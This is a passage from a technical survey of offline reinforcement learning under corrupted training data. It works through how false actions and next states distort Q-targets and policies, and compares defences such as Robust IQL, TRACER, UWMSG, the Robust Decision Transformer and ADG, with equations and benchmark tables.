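In the earlier torque example, the true value of torque $a$, after dividing the rewards by ten, is $Q(a) = 5 - (a - 0.5)^2$. The attack changes a logged torque of 0.2, whose value is 4.91, to −0.4, whose value is 4.19.

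1. The altered transition keeps the reward and the next state that the torque of 0.2 earned, so its Q-target is still about 4.91.
2. The Q-network learns from this transition that −0.4 is worth 4.91, which is 0.72 too much. Honest transitions with torques near −0.4 pull the estimate back down. But the attack moves records towards poor actions, and if the data-collecting agent rarely chose those, there are few honest transitions to correct the error.
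3. The policy update copies −0.4 with a weight that depends on the estimate from step 2.

The third step can be worked out for the deterministic policy that Yang and colleagues use with IQL. It minimises a weighted squared error,

$$L_\pi(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\exp(\beta A(s,a))\,\lVert a - \pi_\phi(s)\rVert_2^2\big],$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The best output for a state is therefore the weighted mean of the actions recorded there. Suppose that 70% of the records near one state hold the true torque of 0.2 and 30% hold the false −0.4. At $\beta = 3$, the result depends on what the Q-network believes about −0.4:

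| Estimated value of −0.4 | Weight of a false record relative to a true one | Torque the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 (correct) | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 4.55 (halfway) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 4.91 (fully misled) | 1 | 0.02 |

The weighting almost removes the false records when the value estimates are correct, but it has no effect when they are fully distorted, and IQL then copies the harmful action as often as BC would.

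The false Q-target looks normal because a real action produced it. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that Robust IQL's Huber loss helped less against false actions than its use of a low quantile of several Q-networks did.

### Why random errors partly cancel

A network trained with a squared error tends towards the average of the labels it sees in similar states. Suppose it averages over $n$ such transitions, a share $c$ of them altered. An attack that pushes one dimension to the edge of its box, always in the same direction, moves the average label by

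$$c\,\varepsilon\,\sigma,$$

or 0.3 standard deviations at the usual rate and scale. More data doesn't reduce this error. Uniform random noise leaves an error with a typical size of

$$\varepsilon\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{c}{3n}},$$

which is about 0.03 standard deviations for $n = 100$ and keeps shrinking as $n$ grows.

Something similar happens to the value estimates. If the true torques are spread evenly, some of the records at a torque $a$ really belong to slightly higher torques and others to slightly lower ones. The average target at $a$ is then

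$$(1-c)\,Q(a) + c\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[Q(a - \lambda\sigma)\big] = Q(a) - \frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{3}.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.6, every estimate falls by the same 0.036, so the best torque is still 0.5. Real data are less even and real value functions are not parabolas, so the errors cancel only partly.

If the argument is right, random noise should do more harm when there is less data. Xu and colleagues randomly corrupted states, actions or rewards, and compared learners on full medium-replay datasets and on 10% of the trajectories. Most methods scored lower on the smaller datasets. This is only weak support for the prediction, because a shortage of data lowers scores even when the data are clean.

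### Copying and valuing, tested separately

BC, which only copies, and EDAC, which relies only on values, separate the two ways in which a false action can reach the policy.

Behavior cloning (BC), which only copies the actions in the data, averages 23.8 with true actions, 25.7 with random false ones and 11.6 with adversarial ones. Copying adversarial actions is therefore enough to halve the score, while random errors cause no visible drop. EDAC, which also learns the value of actions, scores 83.1, 77.1 and 33.4. Errors that favor low-value actions seriously harm both methods, but EDAC's weakness may be exaggerated because the attack uses an EDAC surrogate.

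Xu and colleagues describe how corrupted actions harm the Decision Transformer, which learns to copy recorded actions. These actions serve as its training labels, so wrong ones mislead it directly. Xu and colleagues also found that false labels typically produce a larger prediction error than true ones, so a learner has some chance of recognising them.

A rerun by other researchers points the same way. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* doesn't corrupt actions alone, but it compares false states with a mixture of false states, actions and rewards, using three seeds. These are the averages over the three tasks:

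| Learner and attack | False states only | False states, actions and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, random | 34.7 | 34.2 |
| IQL, adversarial | 31.1 | 13.8 |
| Robust IQL, random | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| Robust IQL, adversarial | 43.2 | 33.2 |

Adding adversarial errors to actions and rewards more than halves IQL's score, while adding random errors does not measurably lower it. The adversarial actions are the more likely cause of the drop, because in Yang and colleagues' tests IQL scored about the same with reversed rewards (57.8) as with random ones (59.1).

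### Results that don't fit

The Decision Transformer is the main exception. It scores 10.3 on Walker2d and 15.5 on Hopper with random false actions, compared with 65.5 and 78.0 with random false rewards. It too learns actions with a squared error, so its label errors should cancel. There are at least two possible reasons why they don't. The model takes past actions as inputs as well as predicting them, and errors in an input don't average out in the same way. A large model may also memorise individual false labels. Xu and colleagues found that giving less weight to actions with large prediction errors reduced overfitting to the corrupted data, which gives some support to the second explanation.

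EDAC's resistance to random noise also has limits. On Hopper, doubling the scale lowers its score from 100.8 to 31.9, while IQL's score barely changes. False records place made-up actions in the gaps in the data, where EDAC relies on disagreement among its networks. Because these records carry the targets of real actions, they could make the networks agree on values that are too high. No one has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that false actions should lower EDAC's scores more when the data covers a narrower range of actions. EDAC does score poorly on medium-expert data with random false actions, with 45.4 on HalfCheetah, 48.4 on Walker2d and 23.5 on Hopper, against 61.2, 89.5 and 50.4 for BC. However, false rewards also lower its scores on this data, so the narrow range of actions may not be the cause.

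Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's robustness mainly to its supervised policy learning. When they kept IQL's value functions but trained the policy to maximise $Q$, the score dropped almost to zero. That test used mixed corruption, however, and their conclusion holds less well when only the actions are corrupted. In that case, EDAC, which also maximises $Q$, has a higher average score than IQL under random corruption and a slightly higher one under attack at scale 1. Supervised policy learning protects poorly here because it copies the corrupted actions.

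On AntMaze, random action noise was again the mildest corruption for IQL. IQL averaged 49.0 over four mazes with corrupted actions and at most 18.1 when any other element was corrupted, even though the action noise had a larger scale than the noise in states or next states. Robust IQL scored 47.7 with corrupted actions, so its extra components did not help here.

All of these learners work from a fixed log, whereas He and colleagues apply the same random rule to actions entering an online buffer.

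### When the robot really makes the noisy moves

Other recent experiments add noise to actions during data collection, so the robot carries out the noisy actions and the log records their actual effects.

Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Q-Learning*, used two tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from offline data. In cube-single a robot arm moves a cube, and in antmaze-large a four-legged robot crosses a maze. They changed the benchmark's rule for collecting data so that uniformly random actions replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the usual ones. They chose these tasks because the methods they compared already do well on them with clean data, so a low score is more likely to reflect the noise. To avoid picking a lucky checkpoint, they averaged the success rate over the last three evaluations, at 800,000, 900,000 and a million training steps.

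DriftQL generates several candidate actions for each state. Training pulls the candidates towards the recorded action, pushes them apart and moves them towards higher estimated values. On cube-single, DriftQL had the highest success rate at all three noise levels. On antmaze-large, it led only at 40% noise. At the milder levels it did worse than ReBRAC, which maximises $Q$ with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions.

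Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, use OGBench's "noisy" manipulation datasets. Expert policies collected these with larger Gaussian noise, drawn independently at each step, which covers more states but makes learning harder. Li and Levine kept the parameters from their main experiments and trained 12 seeds. Their method, QAM-EDIT, first learns a policy that favours high-value actions resembling those in the data, then lets a second policy adjust each action within a fixed limit. On the noisy version of cube-triple, a task with three cubes, QAM-EDIT lost only a little performance, while every other method except a variant of their own failed completely.

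That contrast is weak evidence of robustness because scores are low even with the ordinary cube-triple data. In the main results, QAM-EDIT averages only 5 out of 100 after offline training on that data, and the other methods score between 0 and 8, so even a method that fails completely loses only a few points.

Even a strong result in these tests would not answer Yang and colleagues' question, because the log accurately records each clumsy action with its real consequences. The noise may even help a learner, because the data then include the effects of bad actions. But learning is also harder because the behaviour is worse, good sequences of actions are rarer, and each random move changes the states that follow. Corrupting the log, in contrast, leaves the behaviour as good as it was but makes the log wrong about what caused what.

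The two kinds of noise should also affect behaviour cloning differently. Replacing 40% of actions with uniform random ones centred on zero pulls the average label toward zero, so a cloned torque of 0.5 would become 0.3, however much data there is. Random noise centred on the recorded action doesn't shift the average, so a learner could do well in one test and badly in the other.

The same collection runs could serve for both tests. A tester could save one version of the data with the actions the robot carried out and another with the actions the expert intended. The movements would be identical, but the recorded actions in the second version would be false. Comparing a learner's scores on the two versions would separate the effect of worse behaviour from the effect of a wrong record. Neither version would show how a trained policy copes when its own actions are disturbed.

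## What corrupted dynamics do to offline learning

Random noise in the recorded next states is enough to ruin most offline learners. At the standard corruption rate of 30% and scale of 1, EDAC's average score falls from 83.1 on clean data to 0.7, and IQL averages 18.6, which is lower than behavior cloning. The table gives the medium-replay scores Yang and colleagues reported under random and then adversarial corruption of the next states.

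| Learner | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 35.8 / 35.8 | 16.0 / 16.0 | 19.5 / 19.5 | 23.8 / 23.8 |
| Decision Transformer | 33.7 / 35.5 | 54.5 / 57.4 | 65.2 / 57.7 | 51.1 / 50.2 |
| CQL | 29.2 / −1.6 | −0.2 / 3.9 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 9.9 / 1.0 |
| MSG | 1.7 / −1.5 | 7.4 / 0.1 | 12.4 / 0.6 | 7.2 / −0.3 |
| UWMSG | 3.6 / 10.9 | 6.5 / 2.1 | 18.7 / 0.8 | 9.6 / 4.6 |
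| EDAC | 1.5 / −1.3 | −0.1 / 4.3 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 |
| SQL | 35.5 / 10.4 | 15.3 / 2.7 | 24.3 / 18.9 | 25.0 / 10.7 |
| IQL | 36.7 / 26.7 | 17.7 / −0.1 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 18.6 / 9.3 |
| Robust IQL | 43.1 / 35.8 | 78.2 / 60.6 | 51.5 / 65.7 | 57.6 / 54.0 |

(The Decision Transformer's row shows an attack on states and next states together.)

Random noise alone causes most of the damage when next states are corrupted, whereas corrupted actions did serious harm mainly when an attacker chose the direction of the error.

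BC's score shows what a learner could get by ignoring the corrupted element. Under random noise, only Robust IQL, the Decision Transformer and SQL beat BC on average, SQL by about a point. Under adversarial attack, only Robust IQL and the Decision Transformer do.

The attack halves IQL's average but barely lowers Robust IQL's. On Hopper, random noise has already brought IQL down to 1.3, so the attack could hardly lower it further. HalfCheetah shows the effect of the corruption's direction more clearly because three of the weaker methods still work there under random noise. The attack lowers IQL's score there from 36.7 to 26.7, SQL's from 35.5 to 10.4 and CQL's from 29.2 to −1.6. Robust IQL loses 7 points on HalfCheetah and 18 on Walker2d, but its average hides most of this loss because it gains 14 on Hopper, where the spread is ±21.1. Under attack on HalfCheetah, it scores the same as BC,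 so its value estimates give it no advantage there.

### From a false next state to a false target

When the recorded next state changes from $s'$ to $\hat s'$, the Q-target changes by

$$\gamma\big(V(\hat s') - V(s')\big).$$

Suppose a hopping robot earns a reward of 3 at every step indefinitely. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its state is worth 300. If the false next state looks like the start of a fall and $V$ assigns it a value of 0, the target drops by 297, because the estimate of all later rewards comes from that state. A random false reward between −30 and 30 replaces only the current step's reward, so it could change the same target by at most 33.

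IQL's main safeguard is to avoid evaluating actions that are absent from the data, but this does not protect it from noisy next states. IQL learns $V$ at the recorded states $s$ and then evaluates $V$ at the recorded next states. A noisy next state may be a posture the robot never took, so the network has to extrapolate.

The errors are also unlikely to cancel. When a robot is moving well, most random changes to its posture leave it worse off, so symmetric noise in the state tends to produce mostly downward errors in its value. The learner then computes new targets from these distorted values. If the false next states are valued 20 points lower than the true ones on average and make up 30% of the data, the average target falls by about 5.9 in one round of updates with a discount factor of 0.99. If that shortfall recurs in every state, the values settle about $5.9/(1-0.99) = 590$ points too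 low. Yang and colleagues suggest that several baselines get worse as training continues because such updates accumulate errors along the trajectory.

These errors differ from one record to another, so they can change which action looks best, whereas a uniform shortfall would not. IQL weights each recorded action by the exponential of three times its advantage, so overestimating the advantage by 2 multiplies the weight by about 400, unless the program caps the weight. This may be why IQL does so much worse than BC on Hopper, since weights that were merely uninformative would leave it close to BC.

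The results on the medium-expert data, where copying the dataset's actions is a good fallback, fit this account fairly well. With random false next states, IQL averages 83.5 and BC 70.1, while EDAC, which does no copying, averages 10.4.

### Heavy-tailed targets

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution with the same variance. The usual measure is kurtosis:

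$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(X_i-\bar X)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(X_i-\bar X)^2\Big)^2}.$$

The fourth power gives extreme values great weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

Yang and colleagues trained IQL for 3 million steps on clean data, on data with false rewards and on data with false next states. They then computed the kurtosis of 2,048 Q-targets for Hopper and Walker2d. Kurtosis was much higher with false next states than on the other two datasets, while false rewards barely changed the distribution of the targets. The paper reports these results only in a chart, whose kurtosis axis runs from 0 to 6. Its printed formula puts the square inside the sum in the denominator, which would make the result equal $N$, here 2,048, for any data, so the plotted values must come from the correct version.

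A kurtosis of 6 or less does not rule out very large errors when the corruption rate is high, because kurtosis responds more to rare errors than to common ones. If a share $c$ of the targets has large, normally distributed errors and the rest hardly vary, the kurtosis approaches $3/c$, which is 300 when 1% of the targets are wrong but only 10 when 30% are.

Datasets with higher kurtosis generally gave lower returns, but this comparison covers only six datasets. It is also unclear which causes which, because the targets include IQL's own value estimates, and failed training could spread the targets out. A better test is to change how the learner treats outliers while keeping the data the same. When Yang and colleagues replaced IQL's squared error with a loss that limits the influence of outliers, its returns under dynamics corruption improved substantially.

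Squared error is vulnerable because it makes the Q-network predict the average target. Suppose ten transitions have almost the same state and action, seven with a correct target of 100 and three with a false target of 0. The network learns a value of 70, so the action looks much worse than it is.

### Why the minimum of two networks makes it worse

IQL uses the lower of two Q-estimates, a technique called clipped double Q-learning. Yang and colleagues compared standard IQL with a version that has only one Q-network, which did notably worse under most kinds of corruption but better under dynamics corruption.

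The two networks disagree more when their targets contain outliers, so taking the lower of their two estimates reduces the value more. $V$ learns from that minimum, and both networks then learn from targets that contain $V$. If their estimates have a standard deviation of 20, taking the minimum lowers the value by about 11 per round, which would accumulate to about 1,100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. IQL's expectile loss offsets part of this by pushing $V$ upward.

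On Hopper with false next states, IQL's measured average Q-value fell far below zero (the chart extends to −4,000), although the robot's rewards are mostly positive. The version with one network avoided this collapse.

### Robust IQL

Robust IQL changes three parts of IQL. It normalises the observations, replaces the squared error in the Q-loss with a Huber loss, and replaces the minimum of two Q-networks with a low quantile of several. After normalising the data, it repeats these steps for each batch:

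1. Compute $Q_\alpha(s,a)$, the $\alpha$-quantile of the estimates from $K$ Q-networks.
2. Train $V$ towards an upper expectile of $Q_\alpha$, as IQL does with its minimum:
$$L_V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[L_2^\tau\big(Q_\alpha(s,a) - V_\psi(s)\big)\big].$$
3. Train each Q-network separately on the same target with the Huber loss $\ell_\delta$:
$$L_Q(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[\ell_\delta\big(r + \gamma V_\psi(s') - Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)\big)\big].$$
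4. Train the policy to copy the recorded actions with weights $\exp\big(\beta(Q_\alpha(s,a) - V_\psi(s))\big)$.

On Hopper, training takes only about 6% longer than for IQL.

**Normalised observations.** The method subtracts the mean from every state variable and divides by the standard deviation:

$$s \leftarrow \frac{s-\mu_o}{\sigma_o}, \qquad s' \leftarrow \frac{s'-\mu_o}{\sigma_o}.$$

Computing both normalisation statistics from the pooled states and next states means that a posture is normalised the same way whether it appears as a state or a next state. Random noise at the standard rate and scale raises the pooled variance by only about 5%, which hardly affects the scaling. Normalisation brings little benefit on clean offline data, but Yang and colleagues found that it helped IQL across the four kinds of corruption. They suggest that it stops variables with large values from dominating,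 but did not test that explanation separately.

**The Huber loss.** For a residual $x$, the difference between the target and the current estimate, the loss is

$$\ell_\delta(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x^2}{2\delta} & \text{if } |x| \le \delta,\\[2mm] |x| - \dfrac{\delta}{2} & \text{if } |x| > \delta. \end{cases}$$

Small residuals incur a squared penalty and large ones a linear penalty. With $\delta = 1$, residuals of 0.5 and 20 compare as follows:

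| | Residual 0.5 | Residual 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Slope of the squared error | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Huber loss | 0.125 | 19.5 | 156 |
| Slope of the Huber loss | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a transition affects the network's update. One residual of 20 has as much effect as 40 residuals of 0.5 under squared error, but only as much as two under the Huber loss. In the example with seven targets of 100 and three of 0, the Huber loss gives an estimate of 99.6, while squared error gives 70.

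That answer is right only if the three low targets are false. In an environment where the same action really leads to a fall three times in ten, 70 is the correct value, and training with the Huber loss would lead the agent to ignore the risk. The locomotion tasks have nearly deterministic physics, so experiments on them would not show this problem. An engineer whose robot faces rare but real failures should test for it before adopting the defence.

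Robust IQL uses a quantile of its Q-networks' values instead of the minimum. It sorts the $K$ values and takes the one at position $1 + \alpha(K-1)$, interpolating if the position falls between two values. Suppose five networks give the values 10, 40, 42, 43 and 45. The minimum is 10, so a single outlier determines the result. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the position is 2 and the result is 40. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the result is the median, 42. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the position is 1.4 and the result is 22, so the outlier still pulls a very low quantile down. Setting $K = 2$ and $\alpha = 0$ reproduces IQL's minimum.

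The quantile lowers the value of transitions on which the networks disagree and gives the actions in those transitions less weight in the policy. Yang and colleagues measured a larger gap between the mean and the quantile for corrupted transitions than for clean ones. Robust IQL uses disagreement to penalise suspicious records in the data, whereas EDAC uses it to penalise actions that are absent from the data.

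When the networks' disagreement is normally distributed, the 0.25 quantile of five networks lies 0.50 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 0.56 for the minimum of two. The quantile therefore hardly reduces ordinary pessimism, and it helps mainly when one network is far from the others. Yang and colleagues advise a somewhat larger $\alpha$, such as 0.25, when only the next states are corrupted. On Hopper they used 0.5, which removes the pessimism.

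Ablations on Walker2d and Hopper removed each component in turn. Against false next states, the Huber loss mattered more than the quantile. Replacing the quantile with the original minimum of two networks reduced performance less under false next states than under false states or actions, possibly because the Huber loss had already removed the outliers that made the minimum dangerous.

### What the Huber parameter does

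The paper's appendix states that the Huber loss resembles squared error as $\delta$ approaches 0 and absolute error as $\delta$ grows. The printed formula implies the opposite. A small $\delta$ leaves almost every residual in the linear part, so the loss approaches the absolute error $|x|$. A very large $\delta$ leaves every residual in the squared part. In the example with ten targets, the estimate changes like this:

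| $\delta$ | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.96 |
| 1 | 99.6 |
| 3 | 98.7 |
| 100 or more | 70 |

By the formula, then, a smaller $\delta$ gives more protection against outliers.

The experiments seem to fit the appendix better than the formula. Under mixed corruption, $\delta = 0.1$ gave results closest to plain IQL. Yang and colleagues also found that 0.1 usually worked best for corrupted states and actions, where the Huber loss helped less, so a setting close to squared error would make sense. The code may use the inverse of the printed $\delta$, in which case the appendix, not the formula, describes it correctly. The formula may instead be right, and training with nearly absolute error may converge too slowly at 0.1.

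The uncertainty hardly affects the main dynamics results, because five of the six settings use $\delta = 1$, which equals its own inverse. The exception is random corruption on HalfCheetah, which uses $\delta = 3$. Anyone who reruns that setting or tunes $\delta$ should check the loss function in the code first.

### More false next states

Yang and colleagues tested random corruption on Walker2d at rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive to false next states at a rate of 0.1, which alters about 30,200 transitions. Robust IQL held up best across the range, and its lead was clearest for false rewards and false next states. At the standard rate of 0.3, it scored 78.2, against 17.7 for IQL, 7.4 for MSG and −0.1 for EDAC.

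The earlier example shows why the advantage might last over this range and where it should end. The correct target is again 100 and every false target is 0, with $\delta = 1$:

| Share of false targets | Estimate with squared error | Estimate with Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99.9 |
| 30% | 70 | 99.6 |
| 50% | 50 | anything from 1 to 99 |
| 60% | 40 | 0.7 |

Like a median, the Huber loss is governed by the majority of the targets, so it protects well while most of them are right but fails abruptly if more than half are wrong in the same direction. Random errors don't all point the same way, so real performance should decline more gradually. The tests stop at a corruption rate of 0.5 and don't cover adversarial corruption at varying rates, which would come closer to the case where the errors share a direction.

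### Larger errors

At scale 2, most of the methods have little left to lose:

| Learner | Walker2d, random | Walker2d, adversarial | Hopper, random | Hopper, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 16.0 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| CQL | 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| MSG | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| EDAC | −0.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| SQL | 18.5 | 3.4 | 14.4 | 24.3 |
| IQL | 12.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Robust IQL | 77.8 | 66.0 | 45.8 | 29.9 |

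Doubling the random noise lowers Robust IQL's score by less than half a point on Walker2d and about 6 points on Hopper, as the Huber loss should ensure. The loss protects less well against a stronger adversarial attack on Hopper, where Robust IQL's score falls from 65.7 at scale 1 to 29.9, about 10 points above copying. On Walker2d, the adversarial score rises from 60.6 to 66.0, a change well within the spread of ±21.8 at scale 1.

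The scale of the noise also matters. In the AntMaze tests of Yang and colleagues, the noise in next states was only 0.3 standard deviations. Over the four mazes, Robust IQL averaged 36.6, IQL 18.1 and CQL 16.7. CQL did far better with corrupted next states than with any other corrupted element, so corrupting next states is not always the most harmful attack when the errors are small.

### When the data are scarce

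Robust IQL's results on the full datasets do not hold on small ones. Xu and colleagues kept 10% of the medium-replay trajectories, which left 27,937 transitions for Walker2d, and randomly corrupted 30% of the states. They stored the data as whole trajectories, so each corrupted state was also the next state of the previous step. Robust IQL averaged 9.7 over the three locomotion tasks, barely above BC's 8.6, while the Decision Transformer averaged 20.1.

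This test differs from the main one in both the amount of data and the role of the false states, so it does not isolate the cause. The amount of data could matter because the Huber loss needs enough correct targets near each false one to outweigh it, and a tenth of the trajectories supplies far fewer. The Decision Transformer does not estimate $V(s')$, so it has no Q-targets that a false next state could distort. It can also use earlier states to compensate for a false one. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a history of states to Robust IQL.

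Other researchers have not yet confirmed the dynamics scores on the full datasets. The TRACER paper almost certainly reuses those scores, and Chen and colleagues' October 2026 library does not list Robust IQL among its methods.

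## Comparing defences, alone and under mixed corruption

Robust IQL does not try to identify false transitions. Its Huber loss limits the pull of any large error, whatever the cause. Other defences give a suspect transition less weight, repair it, or change how the network fits the whole dataset. Their tests differ as much as their methods do:

| Defence | Treatment of a suspect transition | Elements corrupted alone | Mixed test | Locomotion data |
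|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWMSG | Less weight in the Q-loss | Rewards, next states | Only in later papers | Full datasets |
| TRACER | Less weight in part of the value loss | All four | All four, separate draws | Full medium-replay |
| Robust Decision Transformer | Less weight, then replacement during training | States, actions, rewards | The same three | Mostly 10% of medium-replay |
| ADG | Repair before training | States | States, actions and rewards of the same steps | Full and 10% of medium-replay |
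| CAWR | Less pull on the policy | None | None | Uncorrupted medium, medium-expert and expert |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | None; it changes the optimiser | States | States, actions and rewards, separate draws | Full medium-replay |

Only the tests of UWMSG and TRACER corrupt next states on their own, and only those of TRACER and Robust Decision Transformer corrupt actions on their own. Scores from different papers are not comparable, even when the same element is corrupted. For example, with randomly corrupted actions, Robust IQL averages 72.7 in the tests of Yang and colleagues. In those of Xu and colleagues, it averages 57.8 on the full datasets, with a third as much training, and 12.8 on a tenth of the trajectories.

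### UWMSG: weighting by disagreement

UWMSG, from Ye and colleagues, keeps MSG's separate targets $y_i$ and gives less weight to transitions on which the Q-networks disagree. In simplified form, the loss for network $i$ is

$$L(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\frac{\big(y_i - Q_i(s,a)\big)^2}{\max\big(1,\; u(s,a)/m\big)}\right],$$

where $u(s,a)$ is the standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates and $m$ is the level of disagreement above which the weight starts to fall. With $m = 1$, a transition with a spread of 10 counts a tenth as much as one with a spread of 1.

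The weighting seems to help with false rewards but not with false next states. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* reports that with random false rewards, UWMSG averages 52.8 and plain MSG 20.3. With random false next states, UWMSG averages 3.1 and MSG 7.2. Errors from false next states spread through the value function, so the networks may disagree almost everywhere, and the weights would then no longer single out the false transitions.

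### TRACER: weighting by entropy

TRACER keeps IQL's policy learning and replaces each single value estimate with a distribution of possible returns. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Five critics each estimate 32 quantiles of the return that follows the recorded state, action and reward. A quantile version of the Huber loss trains them towards $r + \gamma Z(s')$, where $Z$ is the distribution of returns from the next state.
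2. $Z$ learns from a low quantile of the five critics through an expectile loss, as $V$ does in Robust IQL.
3. Three further networks reconstruct the recorded state, action and reward, each from the other elements and the critics' distribution. A loss penalises the critics if their output changes when a reconstruction takes the place of the recorded element.
4. TRACER computes the entropy $H$ of the critics' distribution for each transition and multiplies the loss from step 3 by $1/e^H$.
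5. The policy copies the recorded actions, weighted by the exponential of their advantage.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For returns spread evenly over a range of width $w$, the entropy is $H = \log w$, so the weight is $1/w$. A transition with returns spread over 50 points would count a fifth as much as one with returns spread over 10, before TRACER's rescaling within each batch.

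In the printed equations, the entropy weight applies only to the losses in step 3. The policy therefore still copies a suspect action with its full advantage weight, and a suspect next state still enters the target in step 1 at full strength. This may be why TRACER does no better than Robust IQL when next states are corrupted. TRACER averages 56.5 under random corruption and 53.8 under adversarial corruption, while Robust IQL averages 57.6 and 54.0. When actions are corrupted, TRACER has a small lead, averaging 74.1 and 56.6 against 72.7 and 53.8 for Robust IQL. Each TRACER epoch takes about twice as long.

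To check that entropy identifies corrupted data, the TRACER paper compares the average entropy of 32 corrupted transitions with that of 32 clean ones, in 500 batches at a time. The corrupted average was higher in a growing share of batches as training went on. Telling these averages apart is much easier than recognising a single corrupted transition. If corruption raised entropy by a quarter of a standard deviation, the corrupted average would be higher in about 84% of batches, but a random corrupted transition would have higher entropy than a random clean one only 57% of the time.

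### Robust Decision Transformer: correction during training

The Decision Transformer predicts each action from the last 20 steps, so if one step is false, the others provide some evidence about it. It also has no Q-targets that corruption could distort. Xu and colleagues extend the model to predict rewards as well and add three safeguards.

The first, embedding dropout, sets random parts of the network's internal representation of each state, action and return-to-go to zero during training. This keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one feature of a false input. Dropping 10% to 20% worked well, but dropping half or more could lower performance. Removing entire states or raw state variables did worse, because a corrupted trajectory has little redundant information.

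The second safeguard multiplies the loss for each action by

$$w = e^{-\beta \delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the predicted and the recorded action. Rewards have a similar weight. The locomotion tests use $\beta = 1$. Suppose that every Walker2d torque has a standard deviation of 0.6 and that the network predicts the true action exactly. A typical random error at scale 1 then leaves a weight of about 0.49, and an attack that pushes every torque to the edge of the box leaves 0.12. The weighting should therefore suppress full-strength adversarial actions more than random ones. The results fit this. Over nine locomotion, kitchen and robot-hand tasks, Robust Decision Transformer averages 56.3 with random false actions, against 38.5 for the plain version, and 45.3 with adversarial ones, against 22.1.

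The third safeguard starts halfway through training and overwrites actions or rewards in the dataset with the network's predictions when the error is unusually large. It converts each error $\delta$ to a score $z = (\delta - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, and overwrites the value if $z > \zeta\sigma$, with $\zeta$ set to 5 or 6.

The second $\sigma$ in this rule looks like a misprint, but a plain cut-off at six standard deviations would catch hardly anything. If 30% of the actions had errors of equal size and the rest had none, each false action would lie only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For anyone reimplementing the method, the code is the safer source for the rule. Xu and colleagues never correct states. They correct only actions when actions are false and only rewards when rewards are false, which assumes that the user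 knows which element to distrust.

The amount of data changes the ranking. These are the averages over the three locomotion tasks under random corruption:

| Element and data | Robust IQL | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, full data | 22.7 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Actions, full data | 57.8 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
| Rewards, full data | 60.4 | 52.3 | 59.0 |
| States, 10% of trajectories | 9.7 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
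| Actions, 10% of trajectories | 12.8 | 19.3 | 29.5 |
| Rewards, 10% of trajectories | 18.6 | 24.2 | 31.5 |

On the full data, the sequence models perform best only when states are corrupted, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Robust IQL probably needed longer training there. On the small datasets, Robust Decision Transformer performs best whichever element is corrupted.

The table also casts doubt on the Decision Transformer's apparent weakness to false actions. With random false actions and full data, it scores 59.0 on Walker2d and 63.2 on Hopper in the table, against 10.3 and 15.5 in the tests of Yang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues trained it for only 100 epochs, which may have left it less time to memorise the false labels. The low scores in Yang and colleagues' tests are therefore more likely to come from the training set-up than from sequence modelling itself.

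### ADG: repair before training

*ADG* tests whether false states can simply be deleted instead of repaired, assuming every false state is correctly identified. IQL, CQL and Robust IQL regained only part of their clean performance on the filtered data, and the shortfall was greater when the dataset had only a tenth of the trajectories. The sequence models failed on trajectories with gaps. ADG therefore uses two diffusion models to fill the gaps.

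A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a clean sample $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ at step $k$,

$$x^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon,$$

and a network learns to predict $\epsilon$. As $k$ grows, $\bar\alpha_k$ shrinks and the noise takes over. If some of the samples are already corrupted, the network learns to reproduce their errors as if they were real data.

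ADG trains its first model only at noise levels above a chosen step $k_a$, where clean and corrupted samples look almost alike. For example, suppose the data has a variance of 1 and the corruption is uniform at scale 1, which gives it a variance of 1/3. At $\bar\alpha_k = 0.5$, the total noise variance is 0.50 for a clean sample and 0.67 for a corrupted one. At $\bar\alpha_k = 0.1$, the variances are 0.90 and 0.93, so the corruption hardly matters. A higher $k_a$ hides the corruption better but also destroys more of the information the model needs.

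The complete method has four steps:

1. Train the detector on short slices of trajectory at noise levels above $k_a$.
2. Apply it to each original slice and measure how much noise it predicts for the middle step. Label that step corrupted if the amount, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold.
3. Train a second, ordinary diffusion model on the steps labelled clean, ignoring any suspect neighbours in the loss.
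4. Use the second model to denoise the suspect steps, then train any offline learner on the repaired dataset.

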